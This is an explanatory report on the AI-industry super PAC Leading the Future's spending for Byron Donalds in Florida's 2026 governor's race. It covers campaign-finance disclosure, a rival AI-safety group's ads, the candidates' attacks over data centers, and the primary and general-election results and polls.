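On June 1, about a month after the special session, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and ignoring internal and external safety warnings. The suit claims that ChatGPT harmed children with dangerous responses about self-harm, violence and planning crimes, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from minors. Uthmeier said Florida was the first state to sue the company.

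Perez could not block the lawsuit because the attorney general did not need the House's permission to sue. But the state has to prove its allegations in court, and a judgment would bind only OpenAI and Altman, whereas SB 482 would have set rules in advance for every company offering a companion chatbot in Florida.

The suit was against a company whose president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Donalds, the network's candidate, said the same day that states should lead in regulating AI.

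## Where did the money go, and what did the advertisements say?

Leading the Future pledged $5 million, but public records show only $3 million, which the super PAC sent to its Florida committee on March 4, 2026. By June, about $2.25 million of that had gone to one media company. The advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI. No known record shows what became of the other $2 million or of the promised educational effort, and it is unclear whether the group kept advertising after the August primary.

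### From the donors to the airwaves

By early March, Andreessen Horowitz had given the super PAC $50 million and the Brockmans $25 million. The super PAC pools its contributions, so nobody can say whose dollars went to Florida. If the transfer were divided in proportion to the gifts, the firm's share would be about $2 million, the couple's about $1 million, and Perplexity's roughly $4,000.

The super PAC could easily afford the payment. It had $39.3 million at the start of the year, received another $25 million on February 11, and sent $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big on February 24. Leading the Future listed the Florida payment separately in its quarterly report to the FEC, as a contribution to a "non-federal committee."

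American Mission Florida spent most of the money quickly. It put $2 million toward pro-Donalds advertisements in March, according to a Florida Politics report cited by Suncoast Searchlight. Jacksonville Today reported that television stations' filings with the Federal Communications Commission show purchases across the state. WFLA-TV in Tampa, for example, received about $63,000 for 15-second spots and a similar amount for 30-second spots between early March and early April. Florida Politics reported in April that the committee had concentrated its advertising in the Tampa Bay market and the Panhandle.

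Apart from a bank, the committee had paid only one company, Summit Ridge Media Group, according to state Division of Elections records checked at the end of April and attached to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026). The company's Florida income is therefore a good measure of the committee's spending. Transparency USA's *Payees*, which ranks recipients of Florida campaign money, put that income at $2,251,165.83 by June, the tenth-largest total in the state. If American Mission Florida was still the company's only Florida client, the committee had spent 75 percent of its $3 million and had a little under $750,000 left.

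In mid-August, Insurance Journal, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, reported that the network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds. This was a running total, so it should not be added to the $2 million from March. It is close to what the committee had already paid Summit Ridge by June, which suggests the group bought little new advertising over the summer. But "more than $2 million" could include several hundred thousand dollars of extra spending.

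| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | about $5 million | early February 2026 |
| Transfer to American Mission Florida | $3 million | March 4 |
| First reported advertising | about $2 million | March |
| Payments to Summit Ridge in Florida | $2.25 million | by June |
| AdImpact's count of advertising | more than $2 million | by mid-August |

### The rest of the pledge

The original pledge covered both advertising and education about AI's benefits. The group may have always intended the $3 million for advertising and the other $2 million for education, but it has not said so.

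The super PAC does not appear to have paid for an educational effort in Florida during the first half of the year. It spent $13.35 million in the first quarter: $10 million on the two federal affiliates, $3 million on Florida, and about $350,000 on consultants, lawyers and insurance. In the second quarter it gave each affiliate another $10 million and finished with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had begun that quarter with $51.1 million, so those two transfers alone would have left about $31.1 million. Another $2 million for Florida would have required new money, and Citation Needed lists no large gift to the super PAC after February.

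The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, could have paid instead, using money from donors it does not have to name. According to the Campaign Legal Center's complaint, Wired reported in May that the nonprofit was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, says the nonprofit also ran "paid awareness campaigns" for the state legislators the network endorsed in Florida and seven other states, without disclosing the cost. Either activity might count as education. But the influencer campaign was national, the awareness campaigns supported legislators, and no public evidence connects either to the Donalds pledge.

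Leading the Future had probably not spent the full $5 million by the August 18 primary, unless Build American AI spent a large undisclosed sum in Florida.

Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June, enough to keep supporting Donalds afterwards, and his general election turned out to be close. No known filing or advertising count shows that it did. Later filings should show whether it did, because the super PAC has to report any further transfer to the FEC and the Florida committee has to report its spending to the state.

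### The property appraiser and the Staples store

American Mission Florida registered with the state in February with Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser since 2009, as its chairman. Suncoast Searchlight found no sign of close ties to the AI industry in his ethics disclosures, and he is neither a major donor nor known for working on campaigns. American Mission Florida appears to be the only political committee he chairs. Neither he nor Leading the Future answered the outlet's questions about his role.

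As chairman, Furst formally heads the committee that spent the money. But the national group had announced which candidate it would support before the committee had any funds, so he did not make the most important decision. It is unknown whether he had any say over the advertisements. Suncoast Searchlight's headline, which has him "moving millions from AI moguls," may therefore overstate his role.

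The committee gave the state the Tallahassee address of a Staples store. The federal report lists the same kind of address, a number on North Monroe Street followed by "Number 1221." The Staples address suggests that the Florida committee had no office of its own, which is unsurprising for an organization with one donor and one main supplier. Other parts of the network also seem to use rented mailboxes. American Mission's Nevada address, for example, includes "PMB," a common abbreviation for a private mailbox.

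### What disclosure reveals

At the end of April, the state's database listed only one contributor to American Mission Florida, Leading the Future. The names of Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans appear only in the super PAC's federal reports. Aubrey Jewett, the University of Central Florida political scientist, told Suncoast Searchlight that committees often pass money to one another to obscure who is supporting whom, which he called "a form of political money laundering." He meant that the practice makes donors harder to trace. Florida law allows a committee to accept a contribution of this size.

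Compared with the practice Jewett described, the money took a short route. It passed through one super PAC and one state committee, and both disclosed where it came from. But someone relying on Transformer's campaign finance tracker or Citation Needed's overview of the network could reasonably conclude that the network had spent nothing on Donalds, because both follow federal elections. Transformer lists the super PAC's transfers to other super PACs, which came to $20 million by the end of March, and shows that it made no independent expenditures of its own. The tracker's $24.4 million spending total includes the $3 million for Florida but doesn't list it separately. Citation Needed doesn't list American Mission Florida.

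Leading the Future did not file the report showing the transfer until April 15, after the WFLA spots had finished running. Viewers who had followed the news in February could have guessed who was paying, but they could not yet confirm it from federal records.

The spending is much less well documented. State records show how much the committee paid Summit Ridge, and station filings show who sold the airtime, but neither shows who wrote and filmed the advertisements or how much Summit Ridge kept.

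### The complaint about the federal affiliates

Summit Ridge is also involved in a federal dispute. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate the network's two federal affiliates, American Mission and Think Big. It alleges that they illegally concealed who received more than $10.5 million by routing the money through shell companies. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge about $4.2 million, and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $6.5 million, in each case well over 90 percent of the super PAC's spending.

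The two companies were both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. According to the complaint, neither has a website or any apparent clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including television advertising, text messages and, in Think Big's case, polling. Different specialist firms usually provide these services, so the Campaign Legal Center concludes that the companies were passing the money on.

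Paying a company that hires subcontractors is not itself a violation. Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but a 1983 FEC opinion allowed a presidential campaign to leave out the firms its media company hired. The FEC allowed this because the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail these tests.

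The complaint's evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. According to the complaint itself, public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. The FEC might also read the rule more narrowly. In an earlier case, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the first company was a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center disagrees and was challenging the dismissal in court.

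The complaint mentions American Mission Florida because the committee was Summit Ridge's only other known client, which supports the claim that the company worked solely for the network. It does not accuse the committee of anything. Neither American Mission nor Think Big is known to have replied publicly. The arrangement continued for at least a month, since American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists about $220,000 in June payments to Summit Ridge for advertising and text messages supporting Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma.

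The allegation still matters for the Florida money because American Mission Florida also paid for its advertising through Summit Ridge, so the public cannot check whether the people who made its advertisements also worked for Donalds. The Campaign Legal Center points out that hidden subcontractors make illegal coordination harder to detect, and that such coordination can happen when a campaign and an outside group use the same firm. There is no evidence of such coordination in Donalds's case.

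### Trump's endorsement and the silence on AI

Insurance Journal reports that the network's advertisements "avoid any mention of AI" and focus on Trump's endorsement. It attributes them to Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, which would normally mean American Mission, but state records point to American Mission Florida. Neither committee's name suggests AI, so a Florida viewer could have watched the advertisements without learning that AI investors had paid for them.

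Leading the Future has not publicly explained this choice. The simplest explanation is that Trump's support was the best argument for Donalds in a Republican primary. Suncoast Searchlight and Insurance Journal both linked Donalds's large lead to Trump's early endorsement, and a 15-second ad has little room for anything else.

AI was also a risky subject. The observers Sledge interviewed thought its unpopularity was already shaping the AI groups' choices nationally, and it seemed to be unpopular in Florida too. On March 24, while the ads were airing, commissioners in rural DeSoto County approved an AI data center despite local opposition, and some residents worried about its water use. By July, a couple of Donalds's Republican opponents were accusing him of being too supportive of data centers. He responded with an ad saying that companies would not build them in Florida "if you don't protect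 our pocketbooks or our people." A commercial praising his support for the AI industry would have helped his opponents make that case.

A third explanation follows from the view of Jewett and Bela Sullivan of Issue One that the AI groups were buying access. If Leading the Future mainly wanted Donalds to notice its support, the message to voters mattered less than whether he liked it. An advertisement about Trump's endorsement would have pleased Donalds and probably the White House. Neither Jewett nor Sullivan was discussing the content of the advertisements, so this explanation extends their argument.

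The network thought messages promoting AI could work. In January, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told Politico that they would work better if they emphasized a revival of American manufacturing or useful tools for consumers, according to the complaint. The Donalds spots took neither approach, so they cannot have been part of the educational effort. The rival group Public First Action did mention AI in its advertisement for Donalds, but as a danger to children.

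### How the sum compares with Donalds's own money

The $5 million was a large commitment for the network but a modest addition to Donalds's resources. He had raised about $50 million when the group pledged the money, according to the NBC News story copied by NBC News Clone. His total was more than $67 million by the end of March, according to his campaign's *Trump-Endorsed Byron Donalds Raises Record $22 Million Haul in Q1* (2026), and roughly $90 million by July 24, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Ken Griffin Gives $10M to Byron Donalds' Campaign* (2026).

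| Date in 2026 | Raised by Donalds | $5 million pledge, relative to that total | $3 million transfer, relative to that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | about $50 million | 10% | 6% |
| End of March | more than $67 million | about 7% | about 4% |
| Late July | about $90 million | about 6% | about 3% |

Leading the Future's money is not part of these totals, because it never went to Donalds's campaign or his committee.

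Donalds's largest individual donors gave more than the $5 million Leading the Future pledged, of which the group is known to have transferred $3 million. Jeff Yass, an investor who has spent years funding school choice campaigns, had contributed $7.5 million and was the biggest donor in mid-July, according to *The billionaire trying to reinvent Florida schools has a $7.5 million bet* (Yee, 2026). Ken Griffin, the founder of the Miami hedge fund Citadel, overtook him later that month with $10 million.

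Each dollar from the billionaires was also more useful to Donalds than a dollar spent by Leading the Future. Because Florida limits gifts to a campaign account to $3,000, nearly all of the billionaires' money must have gone to his political committee. His side could still decide how to use that money, whereas Leading the Future controlled its own spending.

The group was more prominent on television than these comparisons suggest. Insurance Journal reported in August that Leading the Future and Public First Action were two of the top spenders in the race and had outspent Donalds's Republican opponents. A little over $2 million was enough to make the group prominent because those opponents were spending so little.

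Some reports give much lower figures for Donalds's fundraising, which exaggerates the pledge's relative size. Suncoast Searchlight wrote in April that he had raised $22 million "through the first quarter of 2026," which sounds like a campaign total. The campaign's figure of $22.2 million, slightly below the Miami Herald's $22.4 million, covers only January through March.

A similar number appeared in 2025, when Payne, a reporter for the Florida Trident, wrote that Friends of Byron Donalds had received more than $22 million. That was a running total for his committee alone, much earlier in the race. The AI group's pledge would be 23 percent of $22 million, about three times the correct percentage for the end of March.

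## How did rivals, watchdogs and a competing AI group react?

Donalds's opponents used Leading the Future's pledge against him, but most of the criticism on record dates from June and July 2026, four or five months after the pledge became public. By then data centers were a major issue in the race, and the other candidates usually described the AI money as data center money. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had fought Leading the Future elsewhere, but in mid-July it began advertising for Donalds as well.

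### Criticism of the money itself

Paul Renner, the former speaker of the Florida House, said in a video that Donalds had support from "AI tech bros to build data centers across our state." The Miami Herald quoted him in a June editorial, *Is Florida GOP frontrunner as pro data centers as opponents say?* At a late June event where Donalds also spoke, Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins took "direct swipes" at him over money from a pro-AI super PAC and over a decades-old drug charge, according to PolitiFact. Donalds did not mention his opponents.

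David Jolly, a former Republican congressman who became the Democratic nominee, went further, saying at a church in Lakeland on July 14 that big technology companies were moving in before Florida had suitable environmental rules. "They are using their money to make sure they get to do that," he said, adding that he worried Donalds was aware of it, according to an account his campaign published. The campaign also said that Donalds and allied groups had received nearly $5 million from data center interests, according to The Capitolist's *David Jolly Calls for Statewide Halt on New Data Center Construction* (2026).

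If Jolly's campaign was referring to Leading the Future with that figure, it counted a pledge as money already received. The Miami Herald had made a similar mistake on June 1, when it reported that Donalds "has received at least $5 million" from the group, which had by then sent $3 million to its own Florida committee and nothing to Donalds. If the campaign meant the whole industry, its figure was about right. Jason Garcia, a Florida investigative journalist, tracks donations from electric utilities, technology companies, AI investors and developers with an interest in data centers. In *Data center interests have put $30 million into Florida campaigns* (2026), he counted more than $6 million in support for Donalds by mid-October. In July, he had already put the total above $5 million. The advertising by American Mission Florida, Leading the Future's state committee, would account for roughly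 a third of the October figure.

Donors remained an issue after the primary. When Donalds portrayed Jolly as an ally of socialism in September, Jolly and other Democrats responded by attacking Republican donors, according to *Florida governor's race turns to ideology, affordability and donor ties* (Saunders, 2026).

Neither Governor Ron DeSantis nor James Fishback, the other main Republican candidate, appears to have commented publicly on the pledge. DeSantis had reason to object, since the group was helping his likely successor while the industry fought his AI bills. But when NBC News wrote about his views that month, his aide Taryn Fenske talked about chatbots and child suicide, according to NBC News Clone's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism*. He later complained about politicians siding with "big tech", but he was criticizing the Florida House.

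Watchdogs focused more on disclosure. On April 15, the day the super PAC filed its quarterly report, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, pointed out the $3 million transfer and called American Mission Florida "previously unreported." It said the committee would "presumably" spend money on the governor's race. The committee had already spent about $2 million on the race in March, so even a group watching Leading the Future closely was several weeks behind.

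Garcia later found that American Mission Florida had also given a combined $75,000 to Sam Garrison, the incoming speaker of the Florida House, and Jim Boyd, the incoming president of the Senate. The sum is small, perhaps a tenth of what the committee had left in June, but it matters because both men were about to lead chambers that could pass or block AI legislation.

Opinion writers disagreed about how much the money revealed about Donalds. The Herald's editorial board thought his position on data centers was more nuanced than his rivals claimed, but argued that the support he received also mattered because the industry "would clearly like to influence how the state regulates AI." Rick Wilson, a former Republican strategist, was much harsher in a July essay, calling support for data centers "the position Byron Donalds was bought for." Raw Story's *'Uniquely poisonous' platform could doom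 Trump-backed candidate* (2026) summarized the essay, but the summary does not show that Donalds took the position because of the money.

The Herald's editorial came closer than the candidates did to addressing Leading the Future's main aim, the preemption of state AI laws. Renner and Jolly talked about construction, water and land in their attacks. Those subjects probably mattered more to voters, but the two candidates left preemption largely unexamined.

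### Wider attacks over AI and data centers

When Donalds's rivals talked about AI, they mostly discussed his policies and did not mention Leading the Future. In a May campaign statement, Paul Renner called data center development "a reckless gold rush" and accused unnamed politicians of wanting to make Florida "the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost." He almost certainly meant Donalds. On June 3, Renner promised to ask the legislature for a "full halt" to the largest centers. The Herald's editorial board doubted he would get one, since lawmakers had just refused DeSantis's more modest AI rules.

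Fishback made opposition to data centers central to his campaign, according to Fortune (2026). He, Collins and Renner spent a good part of a July 2 debate on the governor's role in regulating data centers, and PolitiFact reported that they also criticized Donalds, who had declined to take part. WPTV's *Data centers divide Florida governor's race as voters question the AI boom* reported in September that Jolly wanted a one-year pause on construction to study the environmental, health and economic effects.

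Collins's online supporters used AI-generated videos to attack Donalds's support for AI. One video, about a minute long, shows Donalds as governor in 2028, ignoring a man who pleads for relief from data centers and rising utility bills. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, laugh as police drag the man away. Collins then arrives in a superhero costume and kicks Donalds in the face. The video had more than 70,000 views by June 10, according to the Miami Herald's *'The future' of Florida campaigns has arrived, and it's created by AI*.

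Its creator was Michael Thompson, a Republican from Winter Haven who runs an AI-assisted marketing company. Thompson also made a Lego-style music video called "Data Center Donalds" and a sequel set to "Old MacDonald." He said he had not coordinated with the Collins campaign. But Collins's press secretary and a senior adviser reposted his work, and Collins called the first song "pretty cool."

The Herald saw "a striking contradiction at the heart of Collins' candidacy" because he was warning voters about AI and data centers while some of the most prominent material supporting him was made with AI. Thompson answered that he did not oppose data centers in general but wanted them built in other states, which is at least consistent with using AI. Collins's own record is harder to explain, since as a state senator he had voted for legislation that included tax incentives for data centers.

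The video suggests that Donalds serves the AI industry, but it doesn't accurately show who was paying to help him. Altman is not among the super PAC's disclosed donors, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest.

Donalds's spokesperson declined to discuss the videos with the Herald. Donalds alluded to them at an event in Miami, where he said people should be able to protect their "name, image and likeness." Renner, who appears in one video as a tiny figure in a birdcage, called the videos "over the top" and said Collins should attend candidate forums instead.

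### A rival AI group backs the same candidate

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in 2025 in response to Leading the Future. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First supports both.

The group's best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and had given nothing more by the end of June, when the group said it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, Axios reported in July. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google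 and other AI companies also donated.

Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed counted $12.9 million raised by the three super PACs. Anthropic's $20 million gift brings the traceable total to about $33 million, so the sources of more than half of the $80 million are unknown. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's money could have paid for the Donalds campaign. A spokesman said the gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy and was not for political purposes, according to a news article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. But a nonprofit can describe an advertisement that praises a politician's record as education, and Public First Action has not said which funds it used. Leading the Future's Florida advertising, by contrast, can be traced to named donors.

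Public First Action wants more transparency from AI companies, stronger safeguards, and limits on exports of advanced chips. Insurance Journal reported that it favors state-by-state protections, while Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) described it as a supporter of "strong federal regulation." These positions are compatible, because a group can want Congress to pass a strict law and still oppose a federal freeze on state laws. Michigan Public reported that when Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress."

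Both networks accept some regulatory safeguards, and both say that children need protection online. They disagree most sharply over preemption, which is why their agreement on Donalds was so odd.

Public First Action supported him as part of a $15 million project to promote Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. The first round of advertising cost more than $7 million and also featured Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Some of the project's money was for polling conservatives about AI. Stewart complained in the announcement that AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation," Axios reported. His group had accepted $20 million from an AI company that favored such guardrails.

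In its Florida advertisement, Public First Action praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" in protecting children from AI. Donalds was himself a member of Congress, so "Washington" presumably meant the officials trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Trump was the most powerful of them. Leading the Future's advertisements relied on Trump's endorsement, while Public First Action praised Donalds on a point where he had publicly disagreed with Trump.

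### The two groups' reasons and spending

Stewart told Insurance Journal that Donalds had been "unequivocal that states should have a role to play there," especially while the federal government was slow to lead. Jesse Hunt, speaking for Leading the Future, had praised his support for "American innovation."

The statements do not contradict each other, because Hunt did not mention states and Stewart did not mention innovation. Stewart's is more specific and better supported by the public record. On June 1, about six weeks before Public First Action's advertising began, Donalds said that states "need to lead" in setting AI rules. But even Stewart's statement allows for a later federal standard. A governor could satisfy much of what both men said by supporting state protections until Congress acted and then accepting a light national law.

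By August 17, the day before the Republican primary, Public First Action had spent more than $2 million on ads for Donalds, according to AdImpact figures that Insurance Journal published. Leading the Future had also spent more than $2 million, but it had started in March, while Public First Action took only about a month to spend that much.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its network |
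|---|---|---|
| Announced budget for Donalds | about $5 million | none known |
| Start of advertising for Donalds | March 2026 | mid-July 2026 |
| Advertising for Donalds by mid-August | more than $2 million | more than $2 million |
| Spending in the Bores primary | over $8 million against him | over $15 million for him |

The AdImpact totals are too rough to show which group spent more. They also leave out any spending by either group on education or other work that an ad-tracking firm would not see.

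The same two networks had spent a combined $23 million on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York City that June. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, and Public First's network spent almost twice as much defending him, but he lost to Micah Lasher.

Public First and Leading the Future took opposite sides in Florida's 25th congressional district, on the Atlantic coast. Public First supported Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, in the Republican primary, while Leading the Future supported the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. The two networks backed the same candidates in a few smaller races, including in Oklahoma and New Jersey.

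### Why both groups chose Donalds

Bela Sullivan of Issue One and the political scientist Aubrey Jewett thought both groups were buying access to a likely winner. Sullivan added that the groups were trying to outspend each other and wanted to shape politics "before the most consequential AI-related decisions have been made."

The polls support this explanation. Donalds was leading his Republican rivals by dozens of points when Public First Action got involved, so it had little reason to think he needed its help in the primary. It also passed over Collins and Renner, who were more openly hostile to the industry's plans for Florida and might have drawn more interest from a group that cared only about finding the strictest candidate. That choice is limited evidence, however, because both men were campaigning mainly against data centers, and Public First Action is mainly concerned with how companies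 build AI models and how those models affect users.

Backing likely winners explains the group's choice of other Republicans less well. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the advertising for him could not have been such a bet. It looks more like a reward for supporting AI safeguards, or an attempt to persuade conservatives that such rules fit their politics. The same may be true of the Donalds advertisement. Praising a sitting senator can also be a way to gain access to him.

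Another possibility is that both groups sincerely thought Donalds agreed with them. Each had some reason to, since he had reportedly endorsed a light-touch federal standard in private while also supporting state protections for children. His wife, Erika Donalds, a conservative activist, added to the confusion on August 8 by saying on Fox Business that Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies.

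Public First Action also did not require complete agreement. In February it praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on children's online safety, even though another of her bills would have written Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. A candidate who took a firm position on protecting children could therefore meet the group's standard even without a clear position on preemption.

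If Donalds's views were uncertain, Public First Action may have meant its advertisement to settle them. Telling voters that he stood with Florida against Washington would make it more embarrassing for him to abandon that position as governor. No one at the group has said on record that this was the plan. Leading the Future's advertisements could not have had the same effect, because they did not mention AI.

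Public First Action may also have been trying to offset Leading the Future's influence. Insurance Journal described the group as spending millions to "neutralize or counteract" that influence, and its organizers attributed their fundraising to a backlash against the pro-AI super PACs. In New York, the group could do this by defending a candidate whom Leading the Future was attacking. It had no comparable option in Florida, since none of Donalds's Republican rivals had a realistic chance. Roughly matching what Leading the Future had already spent on Donalds would at least keep him from feeling indebted only to Leading the Future.

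This last explanation best fits the timing. Public First Action was already advertising for other Republicans in February, when the $5 million pledge was in the news, and could have added Donalds then, but it waited until he had publicly broken with Trump over state regulation and Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on him. By then it could praise the June statement, and it had a reason to hurry because of the rival spending. But offsetting a competitor's spending makes sense only if money brings some influence or goodwill, so this explanation depends on Sullivan and Jewett's access argument.

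### The campaign's reply

Gates McGavick, the Donalds campaign's communications director, told Insurance Journal that the candidate "answers to no one but the people of Florida." When a reporter for WUSF, a Tampa public radio station, asked about AI and data centers in July, the campaign replied with a link to Donalds's advertisement about data centers, according to Jacksonville Today.

McGavick's statement was a prediction about how Donalds would govern, so no one could test it during the campaign. Donalds's June 1 remark is some early evidence for it, because he rejected Leading the Future's main demand after the group had paid for most of its advertising. But protecting children from AI was popular, so the remark carried little political risk, and it differed from what he had reportedly said in private.

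The rival spending makes the claim harder to test. Almost any decision on state AI rules will please one of the groups, so a decision that matches a backer's wishes is, by itself, weak evidence that the money influenced it. Donalds may support preemption because Trump does, or sign a child-safety law because parents want one.

A change of position would be more revealing. It would count against the campaign if Donalds dropped his support for state protections without a public reason, especially if records showed that Leading the Future had met with his staff or helped draft his policy. It would also count against the campaign if he adopted Public First Action's wider agenda after showing no earlier interest in it. It would count in the campaign's favor if he made a decision that hurt him with his backers, such as signing a strict AI bill over the objections of both Trump and the industry,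 or publicly telling one of the groups that it had misread him.

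## Did the money help Donalds win?

Leading the Future's money probably helped Donalds very little. He won the Republican primary by about 23 percentage points, far more than $2 million of television advertising could explain. The general election was close enough for a small effect to matter, but the group's known advertising had run months earlier and seemed aimed at Republican primary voters. By November the AI industry's support may have hurt him as much as it helped, because his opponents had linked him to unpopular data centers.

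### The results

Donalds won the August 18 primary with 811,131 votes, or 47.79 percent, according to the official count on Florida Election Watch, the state's results website. Jay Collins had 427,014 votes (25.16 percent), James Fishback had 10.48 percent and Paul Renner had 8.55 percent. Seven lesser-known candidates shared the rest. Florida has no runoffs, so Donalds did not need a majority. David Jolly won the Democratic nomination the same day with 60.95 percent.

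The general election on November 3 was much closer. The Associated Press called it at 9:09 p.m. with Donalds ahead 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). Later returns put him at 50.0 percent, with 4,135,955 votes to Jolly's 4,030,579. His margin was 105,376 votes, or about 1.3 points, in a state Trump had carried by 13.1 points two years earlier.

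Republicans did worse than usual across Florida, but the other four Republicans in statewide races all won by larger margins than Donalds. The Florida Division of Elections' *2026 General Election* (2026) shows that Wilton Simpson, the agriculture commissioner, won 51.06 percent to 48.93 percent.

| Office | Republican winner | Votes | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Byron Donalds | 4,135,955 | 1.3 |
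| Attorney general | James Uthmeier | 4,181,567 | 1.8 |
| Chief financial officer | Blaise Ingoglia | 4,155,220 | 1.9 |
| Agriculture commissioner | Wilton Simpson | 4,164,233 | 2.1 |
| US senator | Ashley Moody | 4,211,733 | 2.9 |

Lack of money does not explain why Donalds finished last. By primary day his campaign had raised $13.7 million and his committee nearly $100 million, while Jolly had raised barely a tenth as much, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Donalds claims GOP primary victory in gubernatorial race*. The comparison with the other four is a little unfair to Donalds, since they already held their offices and he was running for an open seat. He might have lost without his financial advantage. Still, Leading the Future's advertising equaled only about 2 percent of what his side had raised, so it is hard to see how it could have made much difference.

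### Primary polls before and after the advertising

Leading the Future's advertisements began in early March 2026. In the preceding months, Donalds led Collins, Fishback and Renner in every published poll that tested him against them. The only Republican who polled close to or ahead of him was Casey DeSantis, the governor's wife, who did not enter the race.

Polling firms use different methods, so the fairest comparison is between polls by the same firm. Three firms polled the primary before and after the advertisements began. *Fabrizio, Lee & Associates Poll* (Costeines, 2026) reported a nine-point rise for Donalds between that firm's January and spring surveys, and the other two firms found similar or larger gains.

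| Firm | Before | After | Donalds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrizio, Lee & Associates | January 4–6 (600 people) | April 26–30 (420 people) | 45% to 54% | 41% to 28% |
| The Tyson Group | December 8–9, 2025 (800 people) | July 8–11 (600 people) | 38% to 48% | 49% to 27% |
| Targoz Market Research | February 13–16 (401 people) | July 20–26 (592 people) | 33% to 47% | 40% to 20% |

In each case, the number of undecided voters fell by more than Donalds gained. Republicans who had not been paying attention were making up their minds, and many would have chosen the front-runner with Trump's endorsement even if an AI group had not advertised for him.

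His support did not keep growing, either. A Fabrizio, Lee & Associates poll put him at 53 percent in mid-July, about the same as in April, and he finished below 48 percent. Collins averaged about 15 percent in the final polls but won 25 percent of the vote. Many late deciders evidently chose Collins, even though the rival AI group, Public First Action, was advertising for Donalds at the time.

### Polls against Jolly

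The general-election polls show no gain for Donalds. A University of North Florida (UNF) poll is a useful starting point because its results came out on March 4, the day Leading the Future sent $3 million to its Florida committee. *UNF POLL* (Costeines, 2026) reported that Donalds led Jolly by 42 percent to 36 percent.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Donalds | Jolly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
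| UNF | October 15–25, 2025 | 728 | 45% | 34% | 11 |
| UNF | published March 4, 2026 | not reported | 42% | 36% | 6 |
| Emerson College | March 29–31 | 1,125 | 44% | 39% | 5 |
| Echelon Insights | April 3–9 | 406 | 49% | 43% | 6 |
| MDW/EDGE Communications | published April 13 | 1,834 | 41.2% | 40.5% | 0.7 |
| New York Times/Siena | October 19–25 | 813 | 48% | 44% | 4 |
| Election result | November 3 | | 50.0% | 48.7% | 1.3 |

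The October 2025 figures are less certain than the others because they come from an automated summary, Particle.news's *UNF Poll Shows Republicans Up Double Digits in Early 2026 Florida Races*. If they are right, Donalds's lead had shrunk by almost half before the advertising started.

Donalds's lead in the Emerson poll (Costeines, 2026, *Byron Donalds Holds 5-Point Edge Over David Jolly in Governor's Race (POLL)*) was about the same as in UNF's March poll, although the advertisements had been running for several weeks by the time of the Emerson poll. His lead was also about the same in the Echelon survey, which the technology trade group NetChoice commissioned (Costeines, 2026, *Echelon Insights POLL*). But *Governor, U.S. Senate races in Florida effectively tied in new poll* (FOX 13 News, 2026) reported a near-tie in the largest sample of the spring. The polls differed by more than any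 single advertiser was likely to move the race.

The polls do not establish that the advertisements failed or backfired. Trump's popularity, the cost of living and both candidates' campaigns could have moved the polls, and nobody knows what Donalds's lead would have been without the extra advertising. The samples were also too small to detect small effects. In a close race, two polls would each need about 39,000 respondents to reliably detect a one-point change in a candidate's support, even if both samples were random.

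A better test would compare places that saw many of the advertisements with similar places that saw few. American Mission Florida concentrated its advertising on Tampa Bay and the Panhandle, which might make that comparison possible. A researcher would also have to account for advertising by Donalds, his opponents and Public First Action. No such study of this race appears to exist.

### What research says about political advertising

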